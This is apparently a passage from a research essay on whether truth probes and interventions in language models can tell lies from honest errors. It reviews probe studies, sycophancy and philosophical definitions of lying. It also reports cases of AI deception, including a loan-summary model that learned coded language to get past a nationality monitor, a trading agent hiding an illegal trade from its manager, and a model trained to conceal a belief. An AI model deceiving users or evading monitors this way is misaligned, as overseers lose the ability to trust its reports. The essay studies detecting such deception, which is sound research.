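The test for a candidate lie may look backward. But if the model chose the myth because it registered the myth as false, a reading of "true" removes the reason for choosing it, so the model should switch to something else. A model that is trying to answer correctly would do the opposite and become more likely to assert the myth. The direction of the change is therefore informative:

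$$\Delta = P(\text{asserts the myth} \mid \text{reading set to "true"}) - P(\text{asserts the myth} \mid \text{reading left at "false"})$$

Suppose the model asserts the myth 90% of the time before the intervention. If this falls to 15%, Δ is −0.75, and the "false" reading helped produce the myth. If it stays at 90%, Δ is 0, and the answer didn't depend on the reading. If it rises to 98%, Δ is 0.08, so the reading made the myth less likely, but other influences outweighed it. The table classifies this last pattern as an error because the reading didn't help produce the falsehood. The case is borderline, though, because a person who says something false despite knowing better may well be lying.

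The same test applies when the statement is true. Suppose the feature wrongly reads "false" on "humans use virtually all of their brains", and the model writes that sentence to mislead. Setting the reading to "true" should make the model choose another sentence. If it doesn't, the mistaken reading probably didn't influence the answer.

This test would miss some lies. A salesperson who calls every car safe is lying about a car they know to be dangerous, but they would say the same thing if they believed it was safe, so Δ would be 0, as it is for an error. The belief might still affect other things, such as whether the salesperson discourages the buyer from having the car inspected. Before calling a false statement an error, a researcher should check whether the reading affects anything else the model does in the same conversation.

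Researchers already use similar interventions on honest answers. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) describes adding a candidate truth direction while a model judges a false statement, to see whether its answer changes from "no" to "yes", and removing the direction while it judges a true statement, to see whether its answer changes from "yes" to "no". These tests can show that the model uses the direction when it answers truthfully. To identify a lie, researchers would need to repeat them in the situation where the model asserts the falsehood.

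The effect of steering a model can depend on which direction researchers use and whether they add or subtract it. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, steering along most subject-specific directions improved truthfulness, but steering along a general truth direction reduced it. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) found that six models that write by filling in masked text contained information about whether code was correct. Adding a direction based on this information didn't reliably improve the code, but subtracting it made the code worse. A researcher who tried only one of these interventions could easily conclude too much or too little about what the model uses.

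### A "false" reading that predicts more falsehoods

A feature can separate true statements from false ones even though its function is to help predict text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) shows how such a feature could arise in a toy setting. Each training example lists two subjects, each followed by an attribute, much like "France, Paris, Peru, Lima". Most examples are accurate, but a small share contain random attributes. Because the accuracy of the first attribute helps predict the accuracy of the second, a model can predict the second attribute better if it encodes whether the first was true.

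Suppose there are 100 possible attributes, and one example in ten has both of its attributes chosen at random. If a model has learned the facts but can't distinguish the random examples from the others, its lowest possible average penalty on the second attribute is 1.12 bits. If it can distinguish them, the penalty falls to 0.66 bits. After "France, London", it should then assign equal probability to every attribute instead of favoring "Lima".

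The later parts of the network need this signal as a measure of how reliable the text is. If a chatbot's truth feature worked the same way, it might read "false" on the brain myth and make further myths more likely. The model's next false claim would then fit the reading instead of conflicting with it. A defender of truth-tracking could reply that the network measures reliability by checking the truth of the first statement, so the feature tracks truth as a means to prediction. Even so, this use of the feature involves no attempt to say only what is true.

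### Right answers that don't reach the output

Several recent studies find a correct internal signal when a model answers wrongly, and most of them support classifying this disagreement as error. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, 1,200 logic problems that asked whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half the conclusions contained a single change that made them invalid, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe tested on argument forms absent from its training had an AUROC of 0.96, meaning it would score a random valid conclusion above a random invalid one 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

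Whether a conclusion was valid even influenced the scores from which the model picks its answer. The model answers "yes" when its score for "yes" is higher than its score for "no", and the gap between them was usually larger for valid conclusions (AUROC 0.89). But the gap was positive on every problem, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so the model answered "yes" even when the conclusion was invalid.

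Moving the cut-off by a single number, estimated from other forms of argument, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Four worked examples in the prompt raised it about as much, mainly by removing the same bias toward "yes". The bias applied to valid and invalid conclusions alike, so the invalidity of a conclusion was not what made the model say "yes". The correct signal opposed the wrong answers, but the constant bias outweighed it. A similar bias could explain why GPT-J was barely better than guessing on CREAK while the probe reached 71.0%.

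Villuri and colleagues also found limits to the hidden signal. The probe still had an AUROC of 0.82 without the premises, so much of its success came from the conclusions' own plausibility. On a spatial puzzle that was too hard for the model, the probe reached only 0.58, which suggests there was little correct information to find. In the four- and eight-billion-parameter versions of the model, the probe's AUROC on the logic problems was only about 0.01 higher than that of the model's own scores.

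A wrong answer about a fact can also come from a weak signal. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, studied wrong answers that eight models gave to questions about people, books and similar subjects. They looked for the first token of the correct answer in the middle layers, and counted it as readable if it scored higher than several other answers of the same type. The three methods they used found it readable in 23% to 43% of failures, while a control probe with randomised labels found it in 10% to 15%. The methods often disagreed about which failures were readable, and all three agreed on only 10% to 16%.

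Ruscio and Thompson then raised the final layer's support for the correct token to the level typical of successful answers. The model ranked that token first in 83% to 92% of failures, compared with less than 1% after a random change of the same size. But failures where the correct answer was readable inside the model were no easier to correct than others, so a readable answer didn't mean that the model had nearly given it. The full answer was correct only 31% to 38% of the time, because a correct first token can lead to the wrong name.

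Sometimes the model answered a question correctly in one format and wrongly in another. When Ruscio and Thompson copied activations from the successful prompt into the failing one before the last quarter of the layers, this restored the correct first token in 56% to 89% of cases. Activations from a different question did so in at most 12%. Changing the format gives a model no obvious reason to lie, so these failures look like errors. Ruscio and Thompson also warn against interpreting a readable answer as a belief.

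A probe and a model's output can disagree about what follows from a prompt's premises, rather than about what is true of the world. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) used 80 questions whose premises contradict common sense, such as that smoking prevents lung cancer. In models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, a probe recovered the answer supported by the premises at least 96.9% of the time, while the models gave that answer only 35% to 52.5% of the time. When Qwen2.5-7B answers "no" to the smoking question, its answer is wrong under the prompt's premises but true of the real world. A monitor that treated the probe's reading as the model's view of the world would flag this answer as a denial of something the model believed.

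Ding and Zhang also tested whether this model uses the signal. Removing the relevant direction almost eliminated the difference between its predictions for pairs of questions with cause and effect swapped, but pushing activations along the direction didn't reliably change its yes-or-no answers. Copying the whole state of a late layer from a matching commonsense question corrected 57% of 42 wrong answers. The model therefore seems to use the direction, but the direction alone doesn't determine the answer. If the task is to reason from the premises, the model's wrong answers are closer to errors than to lies.

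### Agreeing with a mistaken user

Sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's mistaken belief, is harder to classify. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* identifies attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that carry a signal when a statement is wrong. These heads matter both when a model judges an isolated claim and when a user presses it to agree. Silencing them in Gemma-2-2B raised the rate of sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, but changed accuracy on factual judgements only from 69% to 70%.

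The signal therefore makes the model less likely to agree with false claims. When the model agrees anyway, another influence has outweighed the signal, as the bias toward "yes" did in the logic problems. But here that influence comes from another speaker, and a person who knowingly agreed with a falsehood to please someone would be lying. Whether the model is doing something similar depends partly on whether the signal counts as a belief. The unchanged accuracy gives some reason to doubt that it does, because the model can apparently judge facts without these heads. The heads may make the model disagree with users rather than track what is true.

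*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) estimates at each layer which answer the model would choose if processing stopped there. It finds, by contrast, that when the prompt contains a user's mistaken opinion, the model never develops a strong preference for the correct answer. If the model's truth feature also came to represent the user's claim as true, the agreement would be an honest error. However, favoring an answer isn't the same as judging it true. A model could represent the claim as false while favoring agreement from the start, so the two findings are compatible.

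### False answers on request

The closest support for the candidate lie comes from models that give false answers on request. *Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B, using questions that the model got wrong less than 10% of the time when answering normally and more than 90% of the time when told to lie. When told to lie about the capital of Australia, the model began to predict "Sydney" and "Melbourne" in its middle layers while processing the formatting tokens before its answer. It lied less successfully when the researchers stopped those tokens from drawing on the word "Australia" or on the instruction to lie.

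Silencing 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads reduced lying to the rate of ordinary mistakes. With 20 heads silenced, the model, told to make up an answer about Jeff Bezos, stopped describing him as a line cook from New Orleans and correctly identified him as the founder of Amazon. The false answers therefore depended on parts of the network that responded to the request, and the correct answers were still available.

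These experiments interfered with the components that produce lies, not with a truth reading, so they don't establish that the model chose "Sydney" because it registered that answer as false. A more direct test would set the reading for "Canberra" to "false" and the reading for "Sydney" to "true". If the model then gave "Canberra" as its lie, the readings would be guiding its choice.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, came closer to this test. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer "true" or "false" incorrectly, then removed dictionary features that a truth probe relied on. Removing features that the model's answer was also sensitive to changed 13% to 27% of answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed 6% of answers, and removing random features changed 1%. A truth probe can therefore depend partly on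 features that hardly affect the answer.

When Tiwari and colleagues removed the features, 86 answers in a set of 800 statements changed from "true" to "false", and only 4 changed the other way. A model that checks what is true and then states the opposite should show the reverse pattern, because weakening the evidence that a statement is true should make it answer "true" more often. The removed features had pushed the model directly toward answering "true", even though it had instructions to deceive. By that layer, the features may have been tracking the answer the model was about to give.

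*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) examines this possibility by comparing a model's internal states under truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions. Tiwari and colleagues, who build on its setup, report that representations related to truth do change under deceptive instructions. If the truth feature itself flips, it reads "true" on the falsehood the model asserts, and the disagreement disappears. Setting the reading to "false" might then stop the model from asserting the falsehood, as it would for an honest error. To distinguish the lie from an error, a researcher could check the same statement under neutral instructions, where the feature should still read "true" if the model is mistaken but "false" if the deceptive instructions had flipped it.

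## What a lie requires beyond the disagreement

In the candidate lie, a model states the brain myth because its truth feature marks the myth as false. A poker program can do something similar. It stores a number for the strength of its hand, and a low number sometimes leads it to place a large bet that misleads the other players. Few people would call the bet a lie, since a bet isn't a statement and the stored number probably isn't a belief. The model lied only if its sentence was an assertion and the "false" reading was a belief, or at least good evidence of one. Many philosophers also require an intention to deceive.

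### Rival definitions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) starts from the traditional definition, under which you lie if you tell another person something you believe is false, intending them to believe it. The philosopher James Mahon's broader definition also covers cases where you only intend them to believe that you believe it. For example, a crime boss secretly thinks that a henchman is a police informant and tells him, "There are no informants in my organization." The boss isn't trying to make the henchman believe this, but does want him to think that the boss believes it.

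Don Fallis, another philosopher, argued in 2009 that lying requires no intention to deceive. On his definition, you lie if you state something you believe is false while believing that the usual norm against doing so is in effect. Suppose a college dean punishes only students who confess. A student who cheated and tells the dean he didn't is lying, even if he knows the dean won't believe him. Fallis revised the definition in 2012 because it wrongly counted some ironic statements as lies, such as Mark Antony's "Brutus is an honorable man." The revised definition also requires the speaker to intend to communicate something false by the statement.

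*Lying and Deception* considers the suggestion that, even if some lies aren't meant to deceive, philosophers mainly care about the ones that are. AI researchers divide in a similar way. Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of tests by Kretschmar and colleagues, defines lying as a model stating something it believes is false, whatever its intentions. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) add that the model must know in that context that it is lying. They say Liars' Bench counts a model as lying if it holds the contrary belief in any context.

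*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses more narrowly on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome. One of the paper's transcripts shows how far these definitions can differ. A user asks the model Gemma 3 27B how someone probably modified a virus to evade the immune system. The user says the correct answer will help them build a bioweapon, and demands a single letter. Gemma answers "C", which is wrong, and immediately adds that this was "a deliberate attempt to disrupt your stated goal."

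| Definition | Does Gemma's answer count? |
|---|---|
| Mahon | Probably not, because Gemma told the user at once that the answer was meant to get in the way |
| Fallis (2009) | Yes, if Gemma believed the answer was wrong and took the norm against false statements to apply |
| Liars' Bench | Yes, if Gemma gives the right answer when nobody mentions a weapon |
| Cooney and colleagues | Yes, if Gemma knew in this conversation that "C" was wrong |
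| Strategic deception | Probably not, because a model trying to fool the user would have kept quiet |

Gemma's comment doesn't establish that it knew "C" was wrong when it answered, because the comment came after the answer and goes on to defend "C" as a common way for viruses to evade immunity. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, warns against treating a later explanation as evidence of an earlier state. Suppose a researcher asks a model to choose a secret number and reply only "DONE", then asks for the number. If the researcher removes all randomness before the final reply, the model is in the same state in every run, yet it can still name different numbers. Those numbers can't all have been chosen beforehand. Gemma may likewise have come up with its reason after answering. A truth feature's reading just before the "C" would be better evidence of what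 Gemma knew, if the feature represents truth.

Sometimes the transcript contains no useful evidence. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, describe two models that both deny having a particular hidden goal. The one that has the goal is lying, and the other is telling the truth. Hollinsworth and colleagues try to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes are false given everything that precedes its reply, and do not consider intention. They accept any of three grounds for attributing a belief to a model: the conversation contains clear evidence for what is believed, the model asserts it once the researcher removes some pressure to say otherwise, or the model could have done well in training only by taking it to be true.

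The evidence in a conversation and the model's behaviour in other conversations can conflict about whether a false statement is a lie. For example, a search result might correctly report that people use virtually all of their brains, but the model ignores it and repeats the myth that they use only 10%, as it does in every other conversation. Judged by the search result, this is a knowing falsehood, but the model's behaviour elsewhere suggests an honest error.

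Philosophers also disagree about whether speakers can lie when they have no belief either way. Thomas Carson thinks a speaker can lie by stating something they don't believe to be true, even if they don't believe it is false. By that definition, many of a chatbot's invented details could be lies, even if nothing in the network marked them as false. A stricter definition excludes these cases by requiring the speaker to believe the statement is false. A "false" reading could help establish a lie only under the stricter definition.

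### What would make the reading a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for a belief-like state in a language model: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each standard to different degrees, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

Accuracy means the readings are mostly right on questions where we expect the model to have true beliefs. A truth feature can meet this standard fairly easily. The one in the invented test gave the right reading on 907 of 1,000 statements. But researchers can test accuracy only on settled questions, so a good score does not solve the disjunction problem. Herrmann and Levinstein start with true beliefs for practical reasons and leave detecting systematically false ones for later. Detecting honest errors is part of that harder problem.

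Coherence means that readings on related statements fit together. If the readings are probabilities, for instance, those for a statement and its negation should add up to 1:

$$P(\text{the myth}) + P(\text{the myth's negation}) = 1$$

If a probe gave a sentence 0.7 and its negation 0.8, the readings would add up to 1.5 instead of 1, so they could not both be sensible degrees of belief. Early truth probes did badly by this standard. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to a set of common facts, a probe's accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after it had trained on other negated sentences.

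Negation also helps with the disjunction problem. The statement "Humans do not use only ten per cent of their brains" is true, so a feature that meant "true or widely repeated" should be active on both the myth and its negation. A feature that represented truth but misrepresented the myth as true should be active on the myth alone. Coherence is therefore some evidence that the model has a mistaken belief rather than a state with a looser meaning. But it can't rule out every alternative, because a feature for what most people believe would also be active on the myth and inactive on its negation. Herrmann and Levinstein name majority belief as one of several contents that would pass a coherence test.

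Uniformity requires the same method of reading truth to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. The evidence is mixed. Researchers have found some general truth directions, but Herrmann and Levinstein cite work by Marks and Tegmark in which the direction differed even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein adopt this standard partly because it makes beliefs easier to find. A model that tracked truth differently for different subjects would still have beliefs in some sense, so a failure of uniformity is a bigger problem for a lie detector than for the claim that the model has beliefs.

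The last standard, use, is the most demanding. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's illustrations, a model must choose whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple into the rain. If a researcher pushes the model's reading for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward "false" and the model then chooses the newspaper, the reading guides its choice as a belief would. A truth feature that affects only whether the model answers "true" or "false" has passed a much weaker test. For the brain myth, a researcher could check whether changing the reading also changes the model's advice about buying a course that promises to unlock the other 90%.

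A truth feature could plausibly meet the accuracy standard, and also the coherence standard if researchers use negated statements when looking for it. Whether the feature is uniform enough, and whether the model uses it widely enough, depends on the model and would take further experiments to determine. Herrmann and Levinstein don't claim that any current model has a state that meets all four standards.

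Smith and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in attributing a belief to a system to the extent that doing so helps to predict its behaviour, so they don't require an internal representation. By this standard, a model could believe that the myth is false even if no single feature marked it as false. The candidate lie is therefore one form that a lie could take, and a model could still be lying if no such feature were found.

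### Reflexes that look like strategies

Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack clear examples of strategic deception on which to test detectors, partly because simple reflexes can look like strategies. A stick insect's appearance fools predators without the insect doing anything. A dog may whine at the door as though it needed the toilet, then go out and play, but it may just have learned that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical, that suggests a conditioned response. A bluffing poker player, by contrast, would bet differently if they thought the opponent believed something else.

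The most realistic case that Smith and colleagues discuss is a model that Farquhar and colleagues trained to summarise loan applications. A second copy of the model read each summary and decided whether to approve the loan. Training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured groups in more critical language, which passed the monitor and still influenced the decision. It may have worked out how to hide the information each time, or it may have acquired a habit of describing some nationalities harshly. Smith and colleagues expect the second, because the training was so narrow, but say that only further investigation could settle the question.

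On a use-based theory, we can easily say that the harsh language has the function of getting past the monitor, since training favoured it partly because it got past. But the stick insect's shape has a similar function, and the insect has no view of what birds believe. Strategic deception also requires a state in the model that represents what the monitor will detect and that affects the summary. A researcher could test for this by telling the model that the monitor is off. If the model then mentions nationality openly, something in it probably tracks the monitor. If the coded criticism continues, a habit is the better explanation. A truth feature could help show whether the model registers the criticism as unfair, but it wouldn't show whether the model represents its audience.

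Smith and colleagues also discuss a model that researchers fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice. The name may trigger a wrong answer directly, and setting the truth reading to "true" would then not change the answer. Or training may have led the model to treat a different answer as correct when Alice is asking. The feature would then read "true" on the wrong answer, and the model would be making an honest error that its developers caused. The model lies to Alice only if it registers the answer as false and gives it partly because of this.

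Shkolnikov describes a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, it trades and hides the fact, although nothing in it selects silence for its effect on anyone, so judging by output alone can mislead. To look for a real preference, Shkolnikov compares denying a trade that happened, which protects the profit, with confessing to a trade that never happened, which gains nothing. If a model favours only the profitable falsehood, that is evidence that the advantage matters to its choice. In experiments on two families of open-weight models, Shkolnikov found some deceptive-looking behaviour without the mechanism that others had proposed for it. But other experiments showed that what the recipient knew could affect a model's preference for a false answer, which is hard to explain as a fixed reflex.

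### A secret agent and a president

Researchers often get models to deceive by putting them in a story. In one scenario from the MASK benchmark, the model is a secret service agent who guards classified documents under the White House. Only the agent knows that there has been a security incident, and the President asks whether the documents are still safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied by describing how it snapped to attention and kept its face blank, then assured the President that everything was secure. MASK would label this a lie because it contradicts a fact in the prompt. Smith and colleagues think the stage directions suggest that Gemini was writing fiction.

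Smith and colleagues also asked several models whether they would expect to see prompts like those in MASK in ordinary use. The larger, newer models rated most parts of MASK as unconvincing and much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who had probably written the prompts, it often named AI safety researchers. This doesn't prove that Gemini took the story for fiction while it was answering the President, because the questions themselves may have raised the suspicion.

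The intervention test for a candidate lie doesn't resolve this. The documents don't exist, so a "false" reading on "All documents are secure" would presumably concern what is true in the story. That reading could well guide the agent's answer, as the test requires. But a novelist writing a scene in which a spy lies must also track what is false in the story to choose the spy's words, and the novelist isn't lying to the reader. Use-based content can establish that the model represented the agent's statement as false within the story, but not whether the model was asserting it to anyone.

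Mahon's and Fallis's definitions of lying both exclude ordinary acting. An actor on stage doesn't intend the audience to believe the lines, as Mahon requires, and the norm Fallis appeals to isn't in effect there. But the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on lying discusses an actor who delivers a line about a short life so that the audience will think the actor is really dying. This is a lie on the traditional definition, because the actor is using the play to deceive the audience.

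The same distinction matters for a widely used insider-trading experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, in which GPT-4 plays a trading agent, makes an illegal trade and hides the reason from its manager. Shkolnikov points out that the prompt supplied the role and its objective, so the results don't show that the model came up with a deceptive objective itself. That is a fair objection to claims about where the deception came from, but it wouldn't excuse a deployed agent that made real trades and misinformed a real manager. Even if developers had written the agent's role, the manager would rely on its report, and nobody in the conversation would treat the report as fiction.

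### When Gemini says it is Qwen

A prompt can also change what a model believes. In an experiment based on one of the settings in Liars' Bench, Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen, and ordinary questioning rarely changed its answer. It gave up the claim only when they presented convincing evidence or used prompts that resembled attempts to break its safeguards. But if they told it to "pretend" to be Qwen, or gave it the identity of an obviously fictional character, it readily identified as Gemini again when they said it could stop role-playing. They conclude that the plain instruction probably changed Gemini's belief about itself.

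The difference between the prompts is good evidence that Gemini treated the plain instruction as more than role-play. It may also partly reflect the wording of the follow-up, which gave the model permission to stop role-playing. That permission clearly applies to a model told to pretend, but a model following the instruction "You are Qwen" has no obvious role to stop playing.

A truth feature could provide separate evidence. If its reading on "I am Qwen" changes to "true" and guides Gemini's answers, a use-based account classifies the claim as an honest error. If the reading stays at "false", the claim could be a lie, a performance or obedience to the instruction. A change in the reading would also need checking, because some features come to track the answer a model is about to give. The researcher could test whether the new reading affects other behaviour that depends on the model's identity,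 such as which company's documentation the model consults to find out what it can do.

According to Cooney and colleagues, the definition in Liars' Bench counts the claim as a lie whatever this test shows, because Gemini believes in other contexts that it is Gemini. Their own definition doesn't count it as a lie if the prompt really changed the belief. The narrower definition seems right here, because people who change their minds after getting new information aren't lying when they contradict what they used to believe.

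### The model's belief or the persona's

Role-play raises a further question about whose belief should count. According to *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), chatbots are best understood as playing a role "all the way down", with no true voice underneath. On this view, a chatbot doesn't literally believe anything about who won the football World Cup, but it can play a character who does, such as the helpful assistant. If this is right, even a truth feature that met Herrmann and Levinstein's standards might show only what the current character believes.

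Personas don't seem to replace everything about a model, however. *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) placed models in story worlds built from books and scripts, and compared each character's decisions with the model's decisions without the persona. In about three out of four choices, the model's default was one the persona would accept. Where the two differed, the model was more cautious than the character. This suggests that something lasts from one role to the next, though the study concerns choices rather than beliefs, and the default may belong to the assistant character. Experiments with personas that deny well-known facts can test whether truth features last in the same way.

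The choice of standard matters most when a persona is sincere and wrong. Suppose a company sells courses on unlocking the unused 90% of the brain, and its chatbot plays a guru who believes that claim. A customer asks whether it is true, and the guru says yes. Judged by the guru's beliefs, this is an honest error. But the same model would call the claim a myth when answering as an ordinary assistant, and the customer doesn't know that the guru is a character. The answer could count as a lie if we judge it by the model's default belief, and that seems closer to what happened to the customer.

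Default belief also has practical advantages. Researchers can measure it with the procedure from MASK and use the same standard for every persona. They also don't have to decide whether a character in a story has beliefs of its own.

The default-belief standard fails when a conversation gives the model good reason to update its belief. If a user supplies a genuine news report that Poland has moved its capital to Kraków, a model that answers "Kraków" contradicts its default belief without lying. Default belief therefore works better as a starting assumption that researchers drop when the model has evidently accepted new information. The standard also needs a test of whether the model is asserting what it writes, because otherwise a villain's false statements in a story would count as lying.

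The problem is harder when training has given the model something to hide. Cooney and colleagues trained a model to believe that its user is female and to deny knowing this. When a user asks directly, the model acknowledges the belief in its private reasoning but replies that it has no information about the user's gender. Repeating the question without pressure would not expose the lie, because training gave the model a reason to conceal the belief in every conversation. Its consistent answer would be mistaken for its default belief, and the lie for an honest answer. But when the user asks the model to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, it writes "je suis allée", with the feminine ending.

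## What truth features track and what they control

The model that used a feminine ending in its French translation revealed its hidden belief because the belief affected more than its answer to a direct question. Researchers can similarly look for the effects of a feature. An input-based test identifies the text that activates a feature, while an effect-based test changes the feature and measures how the model's output changes. Much of the evidence for truth features is input-based. Such tests can show that a feature reads "false" on a true statement, but because of the disjunction problem they can't show whether the reading is a mistake or the feature represents something other than truth. Effect-based tests can help settle this, and they sometimes suggest a different interpretation of the same feature.

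### What a feature reads and what it writes

A dictionary feature has two sets of weights, as Liu and Deng (2026) point out in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* The reading weights *r* determine which activations switch the feature on. The writing weights *w* give the direction that the feature adds to the activations once it is on. If *x* is the list of activations, *b* a fixed offset and σ a function that turns most responses into zero, then:

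$$z = \sigma(x \cdot r + b), \qquad \text{addition to the activations} = z\,w$$

A feature's input and output weights can concern different things. A feature might activate on "ten per cent of their brains" and write a direction that makes "myth" more likely. A reader would call it a brain feature based on the activating text alone, or a debunking feature based on the output alone.

Liu and Deng compared each feature's reading weights with the vectors the model uses to represent input tokens, and the feature's writing weights with the vectors the model uses to predict output tokens. In the first layers of Llama-3.1-8B, many features recognise a coherent group of input tokens, such as variants of one word, but hardly any promote a coherent group of output tokens. In the final layer, more than half promote a coherent group of output tokens, and almost none recognise a coherent group of input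 tokens. A researcher who checked only the reading weights or only the writing weights would miss the role of many features.

They also switched features off while the model was running. Switching off a feature linked to a particular output token nearly always changed that token's score more than switching off a comparison feature active at the same position. Other features affected attention by changing which earlier tokens the next layer drew on. These features need not match any recognisable word on either side, so a label based on activating text can entirely miss what they do.

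The effect of a feature can also change from one prompt to the next. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, switched off the same feature in many contexts and recorded the change in the model's scores for every possible next token:

$$\Delta^{(c)} = \text{scores without the feature} - \text{scores with the feature, in context } c$$

Few features in Gemma-2-2B produced changes that all pointed in the same direction, as a feature with one fixed effect would. Features that helped the model name a city's country had somewhat organised effects, but usually along several directions. Features that helped it copy a word from earlier in the prompt had scattered effects, which makes sense because the word to copy was different each time.

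A truth feature could therefore have inconsistent effects and still be about truth. As Ludwig's objection to Dretske implies, a "false" reading on the brain myth should lead an honest model to correct the myth and a lying model to assert it. If the reading always made the word "false" more likely, the feature would look more like a representation of the word than a belief. Researchers should check whether the effects vary in the way a belief would explain.

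### The first truth directions and the word "not"

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained small classifiers on a language model's activations for 6,084 true and false statements about six subjects, including animals, companies and inventions. They trained each classifier on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, where it usually did well. Collin Burns and colleagues had tried to find truth without any labels in 2022. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a statement and its negation and looks for a way of turning the activations into two probabilities, *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, that keeps this quantity low:

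$$(1 - p^{+} - p^{-})^2 + \min(p^{+}, p^{-})^2$$

The first term is low when the probabilities add up to 1, and the second is low when one of them is near 0. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give a second term of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.0001, so the method favours confident readings even if the model is unsure. Its accuracy was above 80% on many datasets, and it tended to be slightly more accurate than the models' own answers. This suggested that models sometimes represent a statement as true while calling it false.

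Levinstein and Herrmann repeated both approaches with the model LLaMA 30B in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, and added sentences containing "not". These are the accuracies of the labelled probes in the model's last layer:

| Test statements | Negated statements in training | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 82.6% | 72.2% |
| Negated | None | 40.8% | 55.5% |
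| Negated | From the other subject | 52.6% | 56.7% |

Contrast-consistent search scored no higher than 57%, where 50% was the lowest possible score. In two of the three layers, it had learned which sentence in each pair contained "not". In the last layer, it gave sentences without the word an average of 0.97 and sentences with it an average of 0.04. The method's formula rewards this result because the two averages add up to about 1 and are close to 0 and 1. No intervention is needed to see that the method was detecting "not" rather than truth.

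The labelled probes are harder to classify. On negated scientific facts, their accuracy fell to 37.3% in two earlier layers. Guessing would give 50%, and a truth reading with a lot of random noise would end up near that. Accuracy this far below 50% suggests that the probes track a property whose relation to truth reverses when someone adds "not", such as whether the main words in the sentence belong together. "Earth", "orbit" and "sun" belong together in both "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

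But it's also possible that the model itself ignores "not", in which case its truth feature would be wrong about the negated sentence. An intervention could separate these explanations. A researcher would lower the reading on both sentences and ask the model for a verdict on each:

| What the high reading means to later layers | Verdict on "The earth orbits the sun" | Verdict on "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" |
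|---|---|---|
| The sentence is true | Moves toward "false" | Moves toward "false" |
| The words belong together | Moves toward "false" | Moves toward "true" |

In the second row, later layers combine the reading with the word "not" to determine whether the sentence is true, so the high reading on the negated sentence is a correct step in the calculation. Only the researcher's label is wrong.

### Changing the model's verdict

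Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, ran early interventions on truth directions in LLaMA-2 models. They first looked for where a model represents whether a statement is true. They gave the model the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and replaced its activations, one position and layer at a time, with those from the same statement about Toronto. Replacing activations at the end of the statement strongly affected whether the model labelled it true or false, so they searched for a truth direction there.

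To test a direction, they added it to the activations for false statements and subtracted it for true ones. Let *D* be the average probability of the label "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". For false statements, the effect of the intervention is:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{D_{\text{changed}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}$$

An effect of 0 means the intervention changed nothing, and 1 means the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it labelled true ones. If *D* is normally −0.8 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and the intervention raises *D* for false statements to 0.56, the effect is 0.85.

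They found that effect in the 13-billion-parameter model, using a direction made by subtracting average activations. They derived the direction from statements about cities, with and without "not", and tested it on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Its effect from true to false was 0.97. A direction fitted with logistic regression, a standard statistical method, classified the statements about as well but had effects of only 0.33 and 0.52. So two directions can do equally well on an input-based test and differ greatly in what they control.

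Marks and Tegmark also made a direction from text that had nothing to do with facts, using probable and improbable endings. It classified truth worse than chance on some datasets. Yet adding it to false statements about Spanish words had an effect of 0.70, and subtracting it from true ones had an effect of 0.54. They suggest this is because true statements in that dataset were also much more probable as text, with a correlation of 0.95 between truth and probability. The intervention on Spanish words is therefore weaker evidence about truth than the large effects suggest.

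Negated statements would make a better test, because their truth and their probability had a correlation of −0.89. After "The city of Paris is not in", for instance, the model gave "France" the highest probability of any country. If adding a direction to false negated statements makes the model label them true, the direction is unlikely to represent probability. As Marks and Tegmark acknowledge, their work can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed", because they used only simple, uncontroversial statements. Testing that distinction would require popular misconceptions. Changing the model's choice between two labels is also only the weaker test of use.

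### A reading that changes from layer to layer

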